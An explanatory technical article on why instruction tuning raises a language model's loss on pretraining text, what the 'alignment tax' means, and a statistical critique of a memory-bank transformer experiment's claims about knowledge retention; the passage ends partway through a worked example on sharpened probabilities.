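# Why a language model's pretraining loss rises under instruction tuning, and whether knowledge is lost

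## Instruction tuning, pretraining loss and the alignment tax

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to improve its predictions on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues text well but follows requests poorly. Instruction tuning then trains the base model further on examples of requests and good answers. Most chatbots have gone through this stage and usually others after it. Together, these stages are called post-training.

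As a side effect, instruction tuning usually makes a model less accurate than its base model at predicting ordinary text, such as the web pages and books used in pretraining. This does not necessarily mean that the model has forgotten what it learned. Prediction accuracy on ordinary text and scores on knowledge tests measure different things, so the tuned model may still do about as well as before on those tests.

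### Predicting the next token

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token. It is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats.

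Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and suppose that a base model and its tuned version assign these (invented) probabilities to each token after the first:

| Token | Base model: probability | Loss (nats) | Tuned model: probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
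| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.59 | | 1.89 |

Most of the loss comes from "capital" and "France". Knowledge of geography would not help predict these words, because a sentence that opens with "The" can continue in almost any way. The one token that tests factual knowledge contributes little to either average and accounts for only about 8 percent of the rise between them.

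Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity, for which *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given those before it. The base model's loss of 1.59 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.9, as if it were choosing among roughly five equally likely tokens at each step. The tuned model's 1.89 nats correspond to a perplexity of about 6.7. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, each extra 0.1 nats multiplies it by about 1.105. Pretraining loss is this average computed on held-out text of the kind used in pretraining. Two models' figures are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized the same way.

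### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning uses the same loss formula as pretraining but applies it to different text. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually mask the prompt, so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss and the model isn't trained to predict what users write. They also use a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the parameters smaller. For the OLMo 2 models, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning. Instruction tuning also needs much less data than pretraining, and around a million prompts can be enough.

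Lambert illustrates the effect of post-training as a whole by comparing how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and remarks about the 2009 calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produce the fact but go on to write different kinds of document, and a measure of how well each predicts web pages would reflect that difference.

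A prompt can also change how a model writes, but it works differently from fine-tuning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of numbers. If a model's prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model will give a very high probability to 64 as the next token. If the model is instead fine-tuned on the list, it will not open with 64, though it will continue the counting pattern once someone starts it. The prompt supplies a context without changing the model's general distribution over text, while fine-tuning moves that distribution towards the texts in the tuning set.

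Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and, for each one, trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. When the scores come from a second network trained on people's choices between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

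To express how far training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise. If $P$ is the distribution the pretraining text comes from and $Q$ is the model, the expected loss equals the entropy of $P$, which is the unpredictability of the text itself, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$. Tuning the model does not change the entropy of $P$, so any increase in expected pretraining loss is an equal increase in the model's divergence from $P$.

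The divergence between two models depends on which model writes the text it is measured on. RLHF commonly includes a penalty on the tuned model's divergence from its starting point, computed on answers that the tuned model writes. A model can stay close to its starting point on those answers and still drift on web pages, where the penalty is never computed.

### How a benchmark scores knowledge

A multiple-choice benchmark uses the same probabilities differently. The evaluator computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the options are Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Madrid. With the probabilities in the table, the base model gives Paris 0.90 and the tuned model gives it 0.80, so both answer correctly, although the loss on the sentence has risen by 0.31 nats.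 Conversely, if a model gives 0.31 to the right option and 0.30 to a wrong one, a shift too small to show in any average can make it answer incorrectly.

The ranking depends on how the evaluator scores the options. A long option has a lower total probability than a short one because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so some evaluators average over tokens. Askell and colleagues, using about two hundred comparisons they wrote, divided the probability of each response given the question by its probability without the question, and this choice significantly affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, changing the scoring rule changed the absolute scores a great deal but left the trend across model sizes much the same.

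The alternative is to let the model write an answer and check it, which rewards a model for answering in the expected form. An exercise in Lambert's book tunes a one-billion-parameter base model on No Robots, a set of about ten thousand human-written examples. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. A grader looking for a short final answer would presumably score the later model much higher, though so little training is unlikely to have taught it many facts.

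### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the common name for what a model loses when developers train it to behave as they want. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term was broad at first. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page, on a forum where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place, includes any disadvantage of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one, such as extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated these in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and suggested measuring lost performance by how much more computation the aligned model needs per task to get back to the old level. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

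Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described the tax as the possibility that aligned models are weaker than "raw or unaligned" ones, and tested for it by running the same evaluations with and without an assistant prompt. The prompt was fourteen invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt on two Python programming tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, but formatting details of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did.

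Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models' lower scores on the programming tests cannot reflect a loss from their weights, and removing the prompt would restore the scores. One of the earliest measurements of an alignment tax therefore recorded a drop in performance with no loss of stored knowledge. Askell and colleagues also tested "context distillation", which trains the effect of the prompt into the weights by minimising a KL divergence, and found a similarly small tax on LAMBADA. They warned that heavier interventions might impose a larger tax. OpenAI did see scores fall on some question-answering and translation tests when it trained InstructGPT with RLHF. According to Canale's summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), Bai and colleagues (2022) found a tax in models below about 10 billion parameters and a bonus at 13 and 52 billion.

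Most later papers use "alignment tax" to mean a fall in benchmark scores, but they differ in the benchmarks and the baseline model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages several benchmarks in the same way and calls the drop catastrophic forgetting. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only the drop in reasoning performance and calls it the "safety tax". *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) uses a baseline model that had already been instruction-tuned, so its figure excludes any damage from that stage. Canale would measure lost capability at a fixed level of safety, so that a method doesn't seem to preserve more capability just because it aligned the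 model less.

Some researchers use a loss or a divergence in place of benchmark scores. Most benchmark scores have no usable gradient, so Sun and colleagues instead use the cross-entropy loss on small sets of general data, such as reasoning and coding problems. They remove from each safety update the component that would, to a first approximation, raise this loss. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) looked for the cause of a tax that arises during instruction tuning itself by tracking the loss on instruction data, and found that late improvements on the training set came mostly from rare words and symbols. Neither work equates the tax with a rise in pretraining loss, but people who interpret such a rise as lost ability also substitute a loss for a score, which is valid only if the loss and the ability change together. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which used KL divergence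 from GPT-3 to measure general capability, warned that alignment constraints may shift a model's distribution without affecting its performance on tasks. Pretraining loss is also a divergence, plus a constant, so the same warning applies to it.

The term "alignment tax" has also spread to training that has nothing to do with values or safety. *MemSFT* (2026) uses it for the damage to general abilities when a model is fine-tuned on a specialist domain (biology, geoscience or law). *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports its use for overconfidence, and *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies it to the sameness of an aligned model's answers.

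*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "alignment tax" when training has suppressed an ability that a careful prompt or a few examples can bring back, and "catastrophic forgetting" when training has erased the ability. The distinction is useful, but one of the guide's tests for it is weak. If the base model succeeds at a task and the tuned model fails completely, the guide classifies the failure as forgetting, although a thoroughly suppressed ability would produce the same result. A figure for the alignment tax is also hard to interpret without knowing what was measured and against which model.

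A rise in pretraining loss shows that a model's predictions have moved away from ordinary text, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost knowledge. Facts may have gone from the parameters, they may remain but be harder to bring out, or the model may only have stopped writing like a web page. *Mixture of Chapters* (Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that had a separate memory with an ordinary model. After instruction tuning, the model with the memory had a higher pretraining loss, 3.2024 nats (perplexity about 24.6) against 3.0574 (about 21.3), but it had kept more of its score on tests of knowledge.

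## An experiment in which the model with the higher pretraining loss kept better benchmark scores

Tibrewal and colleagues trained these two models from scratch to test a new design for a language model's memory. Their main claim is that a model with this memory outperforms an ordinary one that needs about as much computation to train. Forgetting was a secondary question. They discuss the pretraining loss after tuning in one short paragraph of the appendix, where they suggest that the memory kept the model's knowledge stable while the rest of the network changed.

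### A transformer with a memory bank

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in these models), and passes it through a stack of layers that update it. An ordinary layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Facts, grammar and style are all stored in the same weights, so training that changes a model's style can also disturb its knowledge of facts.

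Tibrewal and colleagues add to this a memory bank of 262,208 vectors, each also 768 numbers long. The vectors start at random values, and the optimiser adjusts them during pretraining along with all the other parameters. Comparing every token with the whole bank would take too much computation, so they split the bank into 4,097 chapters of 64 vectors each.

Four of the model's 16 layers read from the bank. In each of these layers, the model first averages the vectors of all the tokens in the sequence. A small component called a router uses the average to score the chapters and picks the 64 with the highest scores. One shared chapter is open to every sequence. That makes 65 chapters, or 4,160 vectors, about 1.6 percent of the bank. Each token then draws on the selected vectors by attention:

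$$H' = H + \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V$$

$H$ contains the tokens' current vectors, and $Q$ contains a query computed from each of them. $K$ and $V$ contain a key and a value for each selected memory vector, and $d_h$, the width of one attention head, is a scaling constant. The softmax turns how well a query matches each key into weights that sum to one. The layer adds the weighted average of the values to the token's vector.

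The router and the queries both use vectors from the ordinary layers, which form the backbone, so the memory depends on the backbone. If tuning changes those vectors, the model may select different chapters for the same question, or retrieve different information from the same chapters.

### The comparison models and the training

The main comparison is with the dense model, an ordinary transformer without the bank. It has 24 layers instead of 16, which brings its compute close to the memory model's. Tibrewal and colleagues also pretrained the 16-layer backbone by itself.

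| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Operations per training sequence (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory model | 16, four with memory | 371.3 | 1.378 |
| Dense model | 24 | 202.9 | 1.487 |
| Backbone only | 16 | 147.9 | 1.069 |

The memory model has 201.4 million parameters in its bank and another 22.0 million in the routers and the matrices that compute queries, keys and values for the memory.

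Pretraining used 9.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. For instruction tuning, the models trained for two epochs on UltraChat 200k, a set of about 200,000 conversations generated with ChatGPT, in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The 3,200 steps of 128 conversations each contained at most 0.84 billion tokens, almost a tenth of the pretraining total, which is a far larger share than usual.

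During tuning, the memory model's backbone had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of its pretraining rate. The routers and memory matrices had half the backbone's rate. The bank's rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the main run.

### What happened to the losses and the scores

| Model | Pretraining loss before tuning | After tuning | Rise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory model | 2.79 | 3.2024 | 0.41 | 16.3 to 24.6 (× 1.51) |
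| Dense model | 2.86 | 3.0574 | 0.20 | 17.5 to 21.3 (× 1.22) |

The memory model started out slightly better than the dense model at predicting web pages, but its loss rose about twice as much, so it ended up clearly worse.

Tibrewal and colleagues evaluated the models on four benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. ARC-Challenge, from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), has grade-school science questions that two simple text-matching programs both got wrong. BoolQ, from *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), has yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. OpenBookQA, from *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), has questions about elementary science facts and how they apply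 to new situations.

The table shows the scores of the three pretrained models, then those of the memory model after tuning with the bank frozen, updated slowly, or updated at the backbone's full rate.

| Model | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | BoolQ (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, pretrained | 26.90 | 31.77 | 57.13 | 36.20 |
| Backbone only, pretrained | 27.46 | 33.11 | 54.46 | 33.40 |
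| Memory, pretrained | 27.87 | 31.44 | 61.87 | 37.40 |
| Memory, tuned, bank frozen | 27.54 | 28.43 | 62.14 | 35.40 |
| Memory, tuned, bank slowly updated (main run) | 27.52 | 28.76 | 62.11 | 35.40 |
| Memory, tuned, bank fully updated | 27.53 | 29.43 | 62.11 | 34.80 |

The claim of better retention rests on ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, the two benchmarks that Tibrewal and colleagues single out. On ARC-Challenge, the dense model fell from 31.8 to 25.1 percent, and the memory model from 31.4 to 28.8. These percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 299, the size of the benchmark's development set, and most of them cannot come from the 1,172-question test set. The dense model therefore went from 95 correct answers to 75, and the memory model from 94 to 86.

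### The division-of-labour explanation

Tibrewal and colleagues suggest that the memory model adapted more strongly to the instruction data while the bank kept its factual knowledge stable, which they call a "division of labor between backbone adaptation and memory anchoring". On this account, pretraining stores factual associations in the bank. Tuning then changes the backbone, so the model writes like a chat assistant and predicts web pages less well. The bank changes little, so the model can still look up the facts it needs for a science question.

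This is right only if the bank contains the facts that the benchmarks test and the changed backbone can still retrieve them. The experiment doesn't establish either point. The obvious check would be to delete or swap chapters and see which knowledge disappears, which Tibrewal and colleagues list as future work.

The runs with different learning rates for the bank come closest to testing whether it protects facts by changing slowly. If it does, updating it at the backbone's full rate should do some harm, but the benchmarks showed none. The fully updated model answered 88 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, against 86 in the main run and 85 with the bank frozen, and on OpenBookQA it answered three fewer than each of the other two. (The appendix labels the main run as one tenth of the usual rate, but the listed 5 × 10⁻⁶ is a sixth of the backbone's.) The instruction-loss curves for the three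 settings also showed no visible difference.

Tibrewal and colleagues conclude from these results that the pretrained bank is retained and is sufficient for post-training. That is possible, but the scores would look the same if the benchmarks depended very little on the bank. Even in the frozen run, the model answered nine fewer ARC-Challenge questions correctly than before tuning. Because the bank's vectors were fixed, the cause of this decline must lie in the backbone or in the parts that read the bank.

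### Scores close to guessing

All the models are small and briefly trained, and most of their scores are close to what guessing would get. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA have four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

This is normal for models of this size. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 410 million parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens, some thirty times as much text as Tibrewal and colleagues used, and all of them did about as well as random guessing on ARC-Challenge. Much larger models can also score near chance on MMLU. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, and the models averaged 25.86 percent on the standard version. The same models averaged 37.47 percent when the evaluators compared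 the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters A to D, so a low MMLU score can also reflect trouble with the format.

On ARC-Challenge, guessing gives about 75 correct answers out of 299. The dense model was only 20 questions above that level before tuning and fell to it afterwards. The memory model was 19 above it before tuning and 11 above it afterwards. The dense model appears to have lost its whole margin over guessing and the memory model under half, but both margins are so small that a few lucky or unlucky guesses would change the comparison.

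The backbone-only model is another reason for caution. It is the smallest of the three and used the least computation, yet it has the best pretrained score on ARC-Challenge, with 99 correct answers. It also beats the dense model on MMLU. If these benchmarks measured differences in knowledge well at this size, eight more layers or a bank of 201 million parameters should presumably have helped.

A different problem with BoolQ is that the tuned memory model did no better than a program that always answers "yes". Clark, Lee and colleagues report that "yes" is the correct answer to 62.17 percent of the questions in the development set. The model scored 62.11 percent, which is about two fewer correct answers out of some 3,200.

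More generally, a model that ignores the passage and says yes to a random share $q$ of the questions has an expected accuracy of

$$0.6217\,q + 0.3783\,(1-q)$$

Answering yes 79 percent of the time, regardless of the question, would give the dense model's pretrained score of 57.13 percent, and doing so 99 percent of the time would give the memory model's 61.87 percent. The memory model's lead of 4.7 points is more than five times the sampling error of either score, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. But it could come entirely from a stronger tendency to answer yes. A model with that tendency before and after tuning would keep its score whatever happened to its knowledge. Counting how often each model answered yes would show whether this explains the scores.

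Even a good BoolQ score would say little about stored facts, because the passage contains the answer. The benchmark mainly tests reading.

### Sampling error in the ARC-Challenge result

ARC-Challenge is therefore the main evidence that the memory model retained more. The dense model's score fell by 20 questions (6.7 percentage points) and the memory model's by 8 (2.7 points), a gap of 12 questions, or 4.0 points. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on how much it would vary with a different set of equally suitable questions.

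Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 0.3177 on 299 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap between the two drops involves four scores, and if all four were independent, its standard error would be 5.3 points, which is larger than the gap.

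The four scores are not independent, because every model answered the same questions. A question that is easy for a model before tuning will usually be easy for it afterwards, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Calculating the standard error of the difference properly requires each model's answer to each question, but a rule of thumb can give an estimate without them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference on shared questions is often about as large as that of a single score. By this rule, each drop has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the gap between the drops has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

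| Assumption | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap divided by its error |
|---|---|---|
| All four scores independent | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Same questions, Wang's rule of thumb | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Same questions, and tuning never turned a wrong answer into a right one | 1.7 | 2.3 |

By convention, researchers treat a difference as statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. By Wang's rule, the dense model's drop passes that threshold, at about 2.5 times its standard error, and the memory model's drop doesn't, at about 1.0. These results don't show that the two models differ, because the gap between the drops is only 1.1 times its own standard error. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the memory model may have retained much more than the dense model, or slightly less.

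Wang's rule may be too pessimistic here, because it describes pairs of different models, and a model and its tuned version probably agree on more questions than most pairs do. In the most favourable case, shown in the last row of the table, tuning only turned right answers into wrong ones, and the gap would be significant. Assuming that the changes in one model are unrelated to those in the other, the gap stops being significant if tuning corrected more than five wrong answers across the two models. That could easily have happened, because each model had roughly 200 wrong answers and scored close to guessing.

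Running the same models on the 1,172 test questions would require no further training and would cut the error from 3.7 points to about 1.9. A gap of 4.0 points would then be just large enough to distinguish from noise.

The memory model's scores on the other benchmarks also fell only slightly. It correctly answered 10 fewer of OpenBookQA's 500 questions, a drop of 2.0 points with a standard error of roughly 2.1. Its MMLU score fell by 0.35 points, about one standard error for a benchmark with 14,042 questions. By these estimates, none of its four score changes is distinguishable from zero.

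### Variation between training runs

Sampling error accounts for the choice of questions but not for randomness in training. Two runs of the same design start from different random parameters and may see the data in a different order, which makes them answer some questions differently. Tibrewal and colleagues report no repeated runs, so their results don't show how much of the gap would reappear with other random seeds.

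Estimates of this variation differ. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that random initialisation or data order alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A later part of the same series (2026) notes that most architectural differences disappeared at this scale on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Madaan and colleagues found less variation among their ten larger models, with a standard deviation of 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge. But that figure comes from 1,165 questions, and random differences between runs should be larger on a set of 299.

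*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports even less variation among three runs that repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on different data. The ARC-Challenge scores were 42.7, 43.4 and 43.2 percent, and the OpenBookQA scores were all between 45.8 and 46.2. But the runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, so their scores vary less than those of complete reruns would.

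Individual answers can also change while the overall score stays about the same. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their random seed, on an easier set of ARC questions and on another science test. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5, so models with nearly the same score disagreed on many questions. A difference of 12 questions between two single runs would therefore not be unusual.

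### Differences other than the memory

Even if repeated runs confirmed the result, they would not show that the memory caused it, because the two models differ in other ways, including size. The memory model has 371 million total parameters and the dense model has 203 million. The comparison matches them on computation, which is reasonable for deciding which design uses computation better, but adding 168 million parameters in some other way might have helped just as much.

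The memory model's backbone, with 148 million parameters in 16 layers, is also smaller than the dense model. A smaller network may have to change more of its predictions to fit the same conversations, which could raise its pretraining loss further even if the bank had no effect. Tuning the backbone-only model and measuring its pretraining loss would separate the two effects. If its loss also rose by about 0.4 nats, the backbone's size would be enough to explain the rise. The appendix gives results for this model only before tuning.

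The change in sequence length also complicates the comparison. Tuning used sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, which included positions that neither model had been trained on, so part of the rise in loss may be due to the new positions rather than the instructions. The longer sequences may also have affected the memory model differently, since its routers had to select one set of chapters for up to twice as much text.

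Tibrewal and colleagues also give no direct evidence that the memory model adapted more strongly. Stronger adaptation should produce a lower loss on held-out conversations, but they do not report the dense model's instruction loss. They infer stronger adaptation from the rise in pretraining loss, but a model can get worse at predicting web pages without getting better at predicting conversations. An unsuitable learning rate, for example, can make it worse at both.

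Using the rise as evidence of adaptation also makes the explanation hard to refute. The memory model's pretraining loss rose more than the dense model's, and the explanation is that the bank freed the backbone to adapt. If the loss had risen less, one could have said that the bank had protected the model's knowledge of web text. Because the bank could be credited with either result, the larger rise gives the explanation little support.

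### What survives

The reversal in pretraining loss is the most secure finding. The memory model's loss was 0.07 nats lower than the dense model's before tuning and 0.145 nats higher afterwards. Loss is averaged over many tokens, so it has much less sampling error than a score on 299 questions. Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the reversal either. Van der Wal and colleagues found training largely stable across fifty runs, and the only two outliers were runs with sudden spikes in loss. A repeat of the experiment could still produce a reversal of a different size, and the cause remains unknown.

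The memory model's pretraining loss rose by 0.41 nats with no clear fall in any of its four benchmark scores. Pretraining loss therefore did not predict how the two models would rank on these benchmarks. The scores can't establish whether the memory model retained what it had learned, because they were so close to guessing that they had little room to fall. The division of labour between backbone and memory bank remains a hypothesis. The dense model's loss also rose after instruction tuning, so a memory bank is not needed to explain such a rise.

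## Why the loss on pretraining text is expected to rise

A rise like the dense model's 0.2 nats is to be expected, because pretraining brings a model's loss on ordinary text close to the lowest value that its parameters allow. Changing those parameters to fit a different kind of text will usually raise that loss. The size of the rise is a poor measure of how much knowledge was lost, because the loss can rise without changing which answers the model gives the highest probability, and the model can lose facts with almost no effect on the loss.

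### Divergence from the pretraining text

The expected pretraining loss is the entropy of the text plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, the divergence from the text's distribution $P$ to the model $Q$. The entropy is a floor under the loss, and the divergence is the model's height above it. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, prove that the divergence between two distributions over sequences is a sum over token positions:

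$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

At every position, the preceding text $x_{<t}$ comes from $P$, which here means web pages. How a model continues a user's request therefore has almost no effect on its pretraining loss, unless the web pages contain similar requests. In principle, instruction tuning could change how a model answers requests without changing its pretraining loss. But the same parameters produce its predictions for both requests and web pages, so changing one set of predictions also changes the other.

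If the base model is already close to $P$, such spillover will almost certainly raise the loss. For example, at a position where the divergence is 0.02 nats, the model's probability for any token differs from the true one by at most 0.1, by Pinsker's inequality. A tuned model with an equally low loss must be about as close to the true probabilities on average. If tuning has moved its predictions on web pages by much more than that, its loss must be higher.

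We don't know how close real models come to $P$, because nobody knows the entropy of natural text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) note in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that researchers use a model's loss as an upper bound on the entropy, and that the bound tightens as models improve. The loss of models as small as those of Tibrewal and colleagues is probably well above the entropy, since larger models trained on more text predict it better. We therefore need a different argument to expect their loss to rise, based on how far the parameters move from the best setting that pretraining could find.

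### Distance and curvature

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, set out this argument. Let $\theta$ be the base model's parameters, $\Delta$ the total change that tuning makes to them, and $\mathcal{L}$ the pretraining loss. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

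The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. After long pretraining the gradient is close to zero, because the optimiser has already followed the slopes downhill, and the middle term nearly vanishes. The curvature in the direction of the change is

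$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta^{\top}H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

and substituting it leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

Near a minimum, a small change to the parameters raises the pretraining loss by about half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction, so doubling the distance quadruples the rise. The curvature at a minimum cannot be negative, so a small step either raises the loss or leaves it almost unchanged. If a change affected only the answers to chat requests, the curvature in its direction would be near zero, however far the parameters moved.

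Meng and colleagues measured how far the weights of two models moved when each was trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, with equally large datasets and the same number of steps. They divided the summed absolute change in the weights by the summed absolute size of the weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, this ratio was 0.00347 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.00143 after reinforcement learning. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it was 0.00944 and 0.00136. If $\|\Delta\|$ differed between the methods by the same factors and the curvature were the same for both, supervised fine-tuning would raise the loss about 6 times as much as reinforcement learning in the first model and 48 times as much in the second. The curvature is unlikely to be the same, so these figures only illustrate how strongly squaring magnifies a difference in distance.

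Some of the parameter changes made during instruction tuning may bring little benefit. *Disperse-Then-Merge* tracked the instruction tuning of Llama 2 7B and found that training loss at first fell about as fast as held-out loss, but nearly 20 times as fast by the end. By then the optimiser was changing the parameters mostly to fit peculiarities of the training set, and such changes can move the parameters as far from their pretrained values as useful changes do.

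### When the approximation fails

The expansion holds only for small steps. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured loss of 60-million-parameter models they had fine-tuned on computer code. The predictions were accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates, and after longer pretraining, the predicted rise was usually larger than the measured one. The expansion therefore gave a rough upper limit in these experiments, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee this in general.

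The formula also leaves out the gradient, which may not be negligible if pretraining stopped early. In that case, the loss can fall if tuning moves the parameters against the gradient. Tibrewal and colleagues pretrained their two models on only 9.6 billion tokens, and more pretraining would presumably have improved both. Their losses still rose, so any decrease from the gradient term was smaller than the increase from the curvature term.

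Tuning data that resembles the pretraining text can have the same effect, because training on it partly continues pretraining. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, analyse a simplified linear model in which the first tuning step is proportional to

$$p_{\mathrm{ft}}(y \mid x) - p_{\mathrm{pre}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the probability of the next token $y$ after context $x$ in the tuning data, minus its probability in the pretraining data. Where the two are equal, fitting the tuning data doesn't require changing the model's predictions. Instruction datasets vary in how closely they match the pretraining data. Watts and colleagues tested a pretraining method that reduces curvature, and it helped least when they tuned on Tülu 3, a general instruction set. They think this is because Tülu 3 is closer to their pretraining corpus than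 the code and music data they also used.

### A higher loss with every ranking intact

Suppose that in some context three tokens are possible, with true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the base model has learned these exactly. Its expected loss is then the entropy, 1.030 nats. Now suppose that tuning makes the model more confident by raising each probability to a power $\beta$ and rescaling so that they sum to one:

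$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

This is the same operation as lowering the sampling temperature to $1/\beta$.

| Power | Temperature | Model's probabilities | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise predicted from curvature (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.542, 0.286, 0.172 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
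| 3 | 0.33 | 0.781, 0.169, 0.050 | 0.227 | 0.266 |

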